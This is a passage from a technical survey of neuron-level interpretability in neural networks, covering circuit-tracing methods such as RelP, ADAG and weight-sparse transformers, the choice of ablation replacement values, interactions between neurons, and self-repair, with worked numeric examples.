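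The benefit of RelP also seems to depend on the units being scored. On a benchmark that scores whole MLPs and attention heads in Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as that of a method based on ordinary gradients. RelP had or tied for the lowest error on only three of the five tasks, though Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method on this benchmark.

The neurons respond to features that make sense for the task. In the "secretaries near the cars" sentences, many of the important neurons at the subject are in the middle layers and respond to grammatical number. At the last token before the verb, most are in late layers and respond to verb forms or pronouns. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. Its automatic description begins "words indicating qualities or categories", so the researchers had to look at the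 example texts to recognise its role.

### From neurons to connections

A list of neurons is not yet a circuit. To score a connection from neuron A to neuron B, Arora and colleagues use the same frozen copy of the model. They multiply A's activation by the gradient of B's activation with respect to A, which gives A's contribution to B. They then convert this into a share of the output:

flow from A to B = (A's contribution to B / B's activation) × B's score

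If A contributes 1 to B's activation of 4, and B's score is 2 logits, the flow is 0.5 logits.

Unlike the simple dot product, this measure accounts for the rescaling of the stream and the routes through attention heads, and it gives a connection little weight if B's gate is nearly shut on the prompt. The researchers also had to decide whether to measure A's direct effect on B or its total effect, which also includes routes through other neurons.

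The comparison of direct and total effects used the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them on each example. Direct effects worked better, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. One likely reason is that a neuron between two others already has its own connections to both, so total effects count the same influence more than once.

Finding the important neurons is easier than finding how they are connected. A person can look at 200 neurons individually but can't read a diagram with 100,000 connections.

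### From Dallas to Austin

The paper's most detailed example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had already traced how a Claude model answers it by replacing the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. They found one set of features that identifies Texas and another that leads from Texas to Austin.

Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many tokens. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

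| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | None given |
| Say a capital | 4 | Includes the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match those found in Claude, but the researchers knew that earlier result when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, which makes the match less surprising. Some labels also depend on the context of this question. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to Houston counts as part of "Dallas".

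Steering provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's new top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected. Steering five of the six groups changed the top answer in ways that fit their labels, but steering the "state" group did not change it. That group may be unimportant here, or other neurons may make up for it.

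They also tested a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions in their dataset. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". On most of the questions, scaling its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This result is more convincing than the Dallas diagram because it holds across many prompts and doesn't require extreme activations.

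### The same method on addition

Arora and colleagues also traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose scores distinguish sums ending in that digit from all other sums. They measured this by how often a random sum ending in the digit gets a higher score than a random sum that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1, and every other digit had at least one neuron that was almost as selective.

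As a control, the researchers looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the answer by other numbers. A model that works in base 10 has little use for remainders after division by 3 or 7, and the values for those divisors stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Apart from 10, the only divisors with clearly selective neurons were 2 and 5, with one neuron each. (The neuron for 2 also stood out for 4.)

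The automatic descriptions hardly mention any of this. The description of neuron 10677, for example, lists first the conjunction "and" before lists. Two-digit additions are rare in the ordinary text used to produce such descriptions, so a neuron's score on a task can reveal a role that its description misses.

### Making circuits readable

Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons as the main limitation of their method. Even the Dallas circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and sorting them by hand is slow and subjective. Their follow-up, *ADAG*, automates the sorting.

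The method describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. One shows how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if both of their lists are similar. This prevents the method from grouping neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, because their effects would partly cancel when someone steers the group. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for the standard k-means method.

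The groups aren't sharply separated, though. They scored 0.07 when there were 16 of them and 0.19 when there were 64, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly distinct ones. The researchers also choose the number of groups by hand.

On the state capitals task, descriptions written by a language model predicted what activates a group about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted the group's effect on the output better than the human labels did, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.65.

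*ADAG* also shows why neuron circuits have to span many tokens. The eight tokens before a neuron's position explained its activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the prediction. A description based on the few words around a strong activation can therefore miss both its cause and its effect.

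### One neuron per layer

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach, selecting exactly one neuron from each layer of transformers that classify photographs. When they scored neurons individually in two models with almost the same architecture, the important neurons were at opposite ends of the network. They argued that every layer must pass information on, so an explanation should include a neuron from each.

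Their algorithm starts at the first layer and adds the neuron that most increases a joint score for the whole path. It then moves to the next layer and never revisits an earlier choice. If a₁ to a_L are the activations along the path and p is the probability of the correct class, the score is

(a₁ + … + a_L) × (average gradient of p with respect to a₁ + … + average gradient of p with respect to a_L)

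The average covers 20 steps as all the activations rise together from zero to their normal values.

For each image, Wang and colleagues zeroed the neurons on the path and measured how accuracy changed. They compared their paths with two alternatives, the most active neuron in each layer and an earlier path-finding method called Influence Pattern:

| Model | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | Neuron path |
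|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07% | −0.50% | −2.40% |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15% | −1.24% | −3.81% |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% |

Neuron paths had the largest effect in every model. Removing 12 neurons caused a large drop of 26.5% in one model, but removing the path left most predictions unchanged in the other three.

The joint score is hard to interpret because it multiplies every activation by the gradients of all the neurons, not just its own. Suppose a path has two neurons with activations 2 and 1, and p rises by 0.1 for each unit of the first and by 0.3 for each unit of the second. Together they raise p by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, but their joint score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The average score in ViT-L-32 was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The score also doesn't measure whether each neuron on the path affects the next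 one, so a "path" is a set of influential neurons in different layers, not necessarily a chain of connections.

Doubling the activations on the path raised accuracy by 2 to 7%, but finding the path requires knowing the correct class in advance, so doubling them is not a way to improve the model.

Images of the same class tended to share neurons, and classes with related meanings had similar paths. The team kept only the most frequent path neurons for each class and zeroed various proportions of the rest. Accuracy held up well, and was highest with just five neurons kept per layer. However, the description of the experiment suggests that the neurons were chosen using each test image's true class. If so, the choice may have revealed that class.

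In Llama's circuits, one step in answering the Dallas question involves several neurons, and the important ones are spread over different tokens. A diagram with one neuron per layer is easy to draw, but it fits these circuits poorly.

### Training a network to have few connections

All these methods try to simplify a network that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small models to have simple circuits from the start (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the proportion of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

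This restriction makes the stream's coordinates meaningful, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. It also makes the link between two neurons easy to read, because the dot product of their weights has few or no nonzero terms.

The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. A circuit's units are neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a coordinate of the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two units counts as a connection.

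The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections, and relies mainly on two neurons in the first MLP. One is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects the mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it identifies the type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

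Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to this average to detect a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.125 from a single bracket among eight. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors, as expected from the circuit. Few neuron-level explanations have been shown to predict errors on new inputs and not just the effect of an ablation.

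The bracket diagram shows only seven units and four connections, but the six channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers also omitted 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that together have another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measure circuit size. They count every coordinate of the residual stream that a circuit uses, and these coordinates are nearly arbitrary in an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues count only neurons, so their 200-neuron circuits do not contradict this result.

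### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues measured capability by the model's loss on its training text and interpretability by the average number of connections in its circuits. They found a trade-off:

| Change to the model | Capability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Set more weights to zero, keeping the total number the same | Worse | Better |
| Add more weights, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same | Better | Better |

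Making the model larger therefore eases the trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Their more modest goal, stated in the announcement *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

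Even in existing sparse models, several neurons often together represent one concept, especially in harder tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of neurons and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models.

Sparse models could still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every sublayer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer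 dense model and a hand-picked signal, so it is unclear whether bridges would work on a large language model.

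## Comparing predictions with ablation results

A neuron-level model predicts how the output would change without a given neuron, and ablation measures the change. The measured change also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation and on how the rest of the network responds, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model is wrong. A match is weak evidence for the model if ablating almost any neuron in the same layer would have had the same effect.

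### Running the test

A fair test has five steps:

1. Write down the predicted effect before ablating anything. Name the output to measure, the inputs on which it should change and the inputs on which it should stay the same.
2. Choose the replacement value and the reason for it.
3. Ablate the neuron on inputs that played no part in building the model.
4. Compare the sign, rank and size of the measured effects with the prediction.
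5. Repeat the ablation with random neurons from the same layer that are about as active.

The output weights give a numerical prediction for step 1. Replacing a neuron's activation a with r should change a token's logit by (r − a) · z, where z is the token's score in the neuron's vocabulary projection. For example, if the activation is 3 and the score is 0.5, setting the activation to zero should lower the logit by 1.5. This prediction ignores the effects of later layers.

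Suppose a model makes such predictions for four neurons:

| Neuron | Predicted drop in the logit | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The model correctly predicts the sign of every effect and the order of the effects. Predicted and measured effects have a correlation of 0.99, but the measured effects are only about half as large as predicted. The model would be good enough for choosing which neuron to ablate, but not for predicting whether the answer changes. For example, if the correct token leads by 1.5, the model wrongly predicts that ablating A will change the answer.

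Few experiments test every part of a prediction about ablation. The experiments on the subtraction transformer tested whether the fitted lines predicted the size of the effect, those on arithmetic heuristics tested which prompts the model does worse on, and those on agreement circuits tested whether a set of neurons is enough to choose the right verb.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested which tasks ablation impairs, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, they used gradients to estimate which 0.1% of the MLP neurons mattered most. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from a contrasting prompt and measured accuracy on every other task.

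| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all task pairs, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. As in the arithmetic experiments, the comparison neurons also matter for something, which makes them a stricter control than random neurons.

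However, some tasks within a domain are nearly the same. The formal tasks include the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. The test also doesn't check the size of the effects, although the gradient scores estimate a size for each neuron.

### Choosing the replacement value

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, such as zero, the mean or a resampled value. Researchers have also proposed using the peak, which is the neuron's most common activation, or the optimal constant, which is the fixed value that reduces the model's performance least.

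A small example shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on 70% of inputs and 5 on the other 30%, and the damage depends only on how far the replacement is from the true value.

| Replacement | Value | Average damage if it grows with the square of the error | Average damage if it grows in proportion to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
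| Mean | 2.2 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| Resampled | 1 or 5 | 6.72 | 1.68 |
| Peak | 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Optimal | 2.2 or 1 | 3.36 | 1.2 |

The mean is the best constant for squared errors, and the peak is the best for proportional errors. In a real network, the damage depends on everything downstream, so the best constant could be a different value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation damages a model's performance. Deletion removes the information that the activation carried about the current input. Spoofing adds false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Researchers who ablate a component usually want to measure the effect of deletion, but their results also include the effect of spoofing.

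Li and Janson's optimal ablation reduces spoofing by choosing the replacement constant with the lowest average loss relative to the original model's predictions. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a random replacement's loss is an average over constants and can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any extra damage from another replacement of this kind must therefore be spoofing.

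One study compared ablation methods on attention heads and whole MLPs in GPT-2 Small, using prompts in which the model has to name the correct one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. This suggests that nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing, in which the replacement value disrupts later computation. The problem may be smaller for a single ReLU neuron, because it often outputs zero anyway.

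Optimal ablation also takes more computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, sets the constant to the mean, then improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The optimal constant depends on the dataset, so it may differ between tasks.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, find the peak without training by sorting a unit's activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. They tested this on randomly selected units in two models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), an image classifier (ViT) and a model that fills in masked words (RoBERTa). The table shows accuracy after they ablated half of the units.

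| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled (best version) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 39.3% | 24.8% |

The peak did best in the three language models, but beat the mean by only one or two points. With 90% of the units ablated, the peak was the worst of the three constants in RoBERTa, at 6.4% against 10.5% for the mean and 11.2% for zero. Resampling did by far the most damage here, partly because the replacement activations came from unusual inputs, such as random characters, tokens and pixels. Activations from ordinary text might have done less harm.

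The units in this experiment were coordinates inside attention heads, which have no nonlinearity of their own. If an MLP neuron is inactive on most inputs, its activation distribution peaks at or near zero, so peak ablation and zero ablation are almost the same for it.

Newer comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement value matters most when researchers ablate a large part of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resampling ablation agreed to within seven points when the researchers removed a component. When they instead kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, 33% of the model's predictions stayed the same with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The paper attributes the higher figure for zeros to a cause unrelated to the circuit. Readers therefore need to know the replacement value to interpret a faithfulness score.

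Setting neurons to their mean activation isn't always safer than setting them to zero. It gave more variable results in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score other models' answers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of running its main experiments with zero ablation and repeating them with mean ablation.

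The right replacement value also depends on the prediction being tested. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a neuron-level model predicts what information about the input a neuron passes to later layers, the mean or the optimal constant gives a better test. Zero is more suitable for testing predictions about permanently removing the neuron to shrink the network.

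### When effects do not add up

Adding up the damage from ablating neurons one at a time can give the wrong total for ablating them together, whatever replacement value is used. For two neurons, the interaction term measures this error, defined here as the damage from ablating both minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. Suppose both neurons have activation 1, and later layers compute an output from their activations a and b in one of two ways.

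| Output | Intact | Without either one | Without both | Sum of the single costs | Joint cost | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

When neurons a and b both equal 1, the output min(1, a + b) is 1. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both reduces it to 0, so single ablations miss the contribution of redundant neurons. The output ReLU(a + b − 1) is also 1, but it needs both neurons, and ablating either one reduces it to 0. Adding up the effects of single ablations therefore counts the same loss twice when neurons work together.

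These signs apply when we measure damage, but they reverse if we measure the change in the output. This is why neurons 2 and 4 of the network that finds the second-largest number had a positive interaction term even though they depend on each other.

The choice of replacement value can hide the interaction entirely. Suppose each neuron has activation 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. On an input where both are 1, mean-ablating one or both neurons leaves min(1, a + b) at 1. For ReLU(a + b − 1), which also starts at 1, ablating either neuron lowers the output by 0.5 and ablating both lowers it by 1. The interaction term is now zero for both functions, even though the network hasn't changed.

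Testing every pair can also miss neurons that back each other up. If the output is min(1, a + b + c) and all three activations are 1, removing any one or two neurons doesn't change the output, so every pair's interaction term is zero. Removing all three lowers the output to 0. Finding this kind of backup by brute force would require testing every possible group of neurons, and 30 neurons form more than a billion groups.

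The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an alternative that scores neurons by an estimate of their Shapley value. A neuron's Shapley value is the average damage from removing it, taken over every possible order of removing all the neurons. In both two-neuron examples, each neuron has a Shapley value of 0.5. These values add up to 1, the damage from removing both neurons, but unlike the interaction term, they don't distinguish redundant neurons from cooperating ones.

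### Interactions in trained networks

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated single neurons and pairs of neurons in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has 20 ReLU neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Setting neuron 12 to zero reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while setting neuron 6 to zero reduced it by 1.4.

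Ablating some pairs did more damage than the sum of their single effects, and the excess was largest for neurons 4 and 16. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s only when both neurons were missing. The benefits of ablation could also exceed the sum. Accuracy on the digit 5 improved by 3.14 points without neuron 5 and by 0.45 points without neuron 10, but by 5.16 points without both.

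Meyes and colleagues interpret the extra damage as redundancy, since either neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. But the same pattern can appear in accuracy without any redundancy. Suppose the correct digit's logit leads the next highest by 3, and each of two neurons contributes exactly 2 to that lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 1, and removing both leaves −1, so only the joint ablation causes an error. The interaction term is zero for the lead and +1 for errors. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by measuring logits as well as accuracy. The paper discusses only a few of the 190 possible pairs, which may not be typical.

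The study includes a way to predict ablation damage without ablating any neurons. Ablating a neuron tended to do more damage if its input weights had changed more from their random starting distribution during training. The team confirmed this trend on 400 neurons from 20 further networks.

There is little evidence on interactions between neurons in language models. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) tested 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, with the two neurons in each pair taken from different layers. They measured the difference between the average logits of two small sets of possible first tokens. For each of 16 prompts, they added up the interaction terms of all the pairs and compared the total with the part of the effect that the neurons taken separately don't explain.

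The correlation between the shortfall and the interactions between pairs was only 0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen. It should be higher if the interactions caused the shortfall. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interactions are mostly noise and that adding up single effects is a reasonable first approximation.

Sixteen prompts are too few to support this conclusion. In a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the interactions could explain none of the shortfall or a good part of it.

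The same study measured the size of the interaction term relative to the joint effect for all 105 pairs of 15 neurons in each of four models. In two models, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the relative size of the interaction averaged 6.4% for pairs in the same layer and 25.9% for pairs in different layers. In Qwen3-4B, the corresponding averages were 2.0% and 2.6%, but only after the researchers restricted them to pairs in which at least one neuron had a clear effect alone. This restriction excludes redundant pairs such as the one in min(1, a + b), where neither neuron has an effect alone.

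Two neurons in the same layer cannot change each other's activations, so their contributions to the residual stream add exactly. Liu and colleagues argue that their effects must therefore add exactly too, but later layers can combine the contributions nonlinearly. For example, neurons a and b could be in one layer, and the next layer could compute min(1, a + b) or ReLU(a + b − 1). In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the 15 neurons are in the last layer, after which little computation remains, so many of the same-layer pairs had little opportunity to interact.

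### The dispute over selective neurons

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) reports that the selectivity of a neuron in an image classifier had little relationship to how much accuracy fell when the neuron was ablated. Neurons active only on pictures of cats were no more important than neurons with no obvious pattern, though it seems natural to predict that ablating the cat neurons would do more damage because they are easy to describe. Networks that had memorised their training images also depended more on individual neurons than networks that could classify new images.

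Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, ablating a neuron that matters for only one class can reduce overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports that when Zhou and colleagues ablated the ten units in one layer of AlexNet that were most informative about a class, the network's probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average.

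Two of the original researchers accepted part of this argument. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a test in which the damage from ablating each neuron was measured on the class it affected most. This damage had a statistically significant but weak correlation with selectivity, of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant.

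Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the disagreement. They trained small classifiers on three image datasets, with 35 to 50 copies of each network, and ablated neurons cumulatively in order of selectivity. When they ranked the neurons of the whole network together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance. When they ranked each layer separately, more selective neurons tended to matter more, at least in ReLU networks.

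This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Consider four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 points |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage, but across all four neurons the correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.61. Neurons in deeper layers tend to be more selective, and Amjad and colleagues suggest that they are also more redundant, so losing one matters less. The researchers prefer cumulative to single ablation because removing one neuron from a network with many redundant neurons often changes almost nothing.

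These results are compatible because selectivity describes only when a neuron is active, while the damage from ablating it also depends on its output weights and on whether other neurons do the same job. Selectivity can suggest which class will lose accuracy, but not how much. The prediction that ablating a cat neuron lowers accuracy on cats more than on other classes is easy to check, whereas the prediction that the neuron matters "for the network" is too vague to test well. Naming the class in advance also avoids the bias of picking the worst-affected class after the experiment, because with enough classes, some class will lose accuracy by chance.

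### Self-repair

Even a specific and correct prediction can fail when later parts of the network compensate for an ablated part. This compensation, called self-repair, happens during the same run and needs no further training. For example, if neuron A adds 2 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron B is active only when that contribution is missing, ablating A may lower the logit by less than 2.

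| Condition | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A ablated, B held at its original activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model correctly predicts that A adds 2 to the total, but ordinary ablation of A lowers the total by only 0.5. Ablating A while holding B at its original activation lowers the total by the predicted 2. The difference between the two results, 1.5, is the amount of self-repair.

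The best-documented case involves attention heads in GPT-2 Small. On prompts like the one about Mary, John and the drink, three heads help the model choose the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

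Self-repair can occur without a dedicated backup. Suppose the residual stream has a value of 4 in some direction, with 2 of it coming from neuron A, and a later neuron always removes a quarter of that value. The final value is 3. Without A, the value starts at 2 and the later neuron removes 0.5, leaving 1.5. Removing A therefore lowers the final value by 1.5 instead of 2, because the later neuron removes 0.5 less than before.

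*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds single neurons that behave in this way. The researchers ablated an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most at each token. This neuron typically worked against the correct token in the intact model and did so less after the ablation, so much of the repair came from weaker opposition rather than new support. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLPs partly cancel what earlier layers write, which suggests that such effects could be common.

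Rescaling the stream also contributes. If the stream is (6, 8), dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation reduces the first coordinate to 3, the rescaled vector is about (0.35, 0.94). The second coordinate has grown even though no component wrote anything new to it.

Self-repair usually shrinks an ablation's effect without changing its sign, so a prediction is more likely to be wrong about the effect's size than about its sign. The predicted ranking of neurons by importance can also be wrong, because a neuron with a good backup may appear less important than a weaker neuron without one. A researcher who sees only a small effect might wrongly reject a correct account of the neuron.

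The backups are even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers examine each component only in the intact network. The two can have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one changes nothing. Researchers can tell them apart only after removing the main component.

Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main components intact and once with them removed:

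growth = size of the candidate's effect with the main components removed − size of its effect with them intact

In the min(1, a + b) example, removing b doesn't change the output while a is present but lowers it by 1 after a is removed, so b's effect grows by 1. This growth equals the interaction term. With several main components, the growth in the candidate's effect includes its interactions with every combination of them, so there is no need to test each combination.

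In GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a documented backup head above another candidate 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact network and 50% for guessing. As a control, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, damage and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the method ranked the backups correctly only about 40% of the time. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. When they held the heads that the method identified at their original outputs, the model's preference for the correct name also fell sharply, as the account predicts.

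Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads. Their exact method needs two ablations per candidate, which is manageable for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads but would take more than 900,000 runs per input for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. A gradient approximation did almost as well on the heads, at 93.8%, and would take much less computation for neurons. The search would still have to start from neurons known or suspected to be important, because it looks for backups to a particular set.

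## What the neuron level gains and what it costs

Instead of analyzing individual neurons, researchers can study whole layers or train a second system to find new units, such as SAE features. Neurons give more detail than layers. For example, deleting a layer can't reveal that two of its neurons cancel each other out. Comparing neurons with learned units is harder, because those units are meant to fix a problem with neurons.

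### What comes free with a neuron

An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so a full list of neurons leaves nothing out. Learned units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually only approximate the original activations, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4 in which replacing a single layer's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE made the model predict text no better than it had 10% of the way through training.

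Neurons have no reconstruction error, but explanations of them can still be inaccurate. The periodic formulas for GPT-J's neurons preserved only about 75% of the model's performance on addition. A circuit of 200 neurons also leaves an error, because the other neurons are fixed at their averages.

Anyone with the model's weights can record its neurons' activations without any extra training, whereas researchers have to train an SAE for each place in the network they want to study.

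Neurons are also easy to follow through training. Neuron 17 has the same position in every saved copy of a model, so a researcher can plot how its weights change. An SAE trained on a later copy may number its features differently or find different ones, and the researcher then has to match them to the earlier ones. But a neuron's function can change during training, so a description written for one copy needs testing again on the next.

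Finally, a researcher can edit one neuron by changing only its weights. But many neurons have several functions, and the edit can affect all of them.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. As *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises it, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features: German text, program code and recipes. German activates neuron 1, code activates neuron 2, and recipes activate both. Later neurons can recover the features as follows:

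German = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

Code = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

Recipe = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

| Text | n₁ | n₂ | German | Code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code with German comments | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| German recipe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows are correct, although neither neuron has a single meaning. The fourth row is wrong because German and code together look exactly like a recipe. In the last row, the layer detects the right features but makes the recipe signal twice as strong as it should be. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Most features are absent from most texts, so a network can gain more from the extra features than it loses from occasional errors.

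Editing a single neuron can also have unintended effects. In the example, setting neuron 1 to zero to remove German changes the activations for an English recipe from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which later neurons treat as program code.

### Principal components in AlexNet

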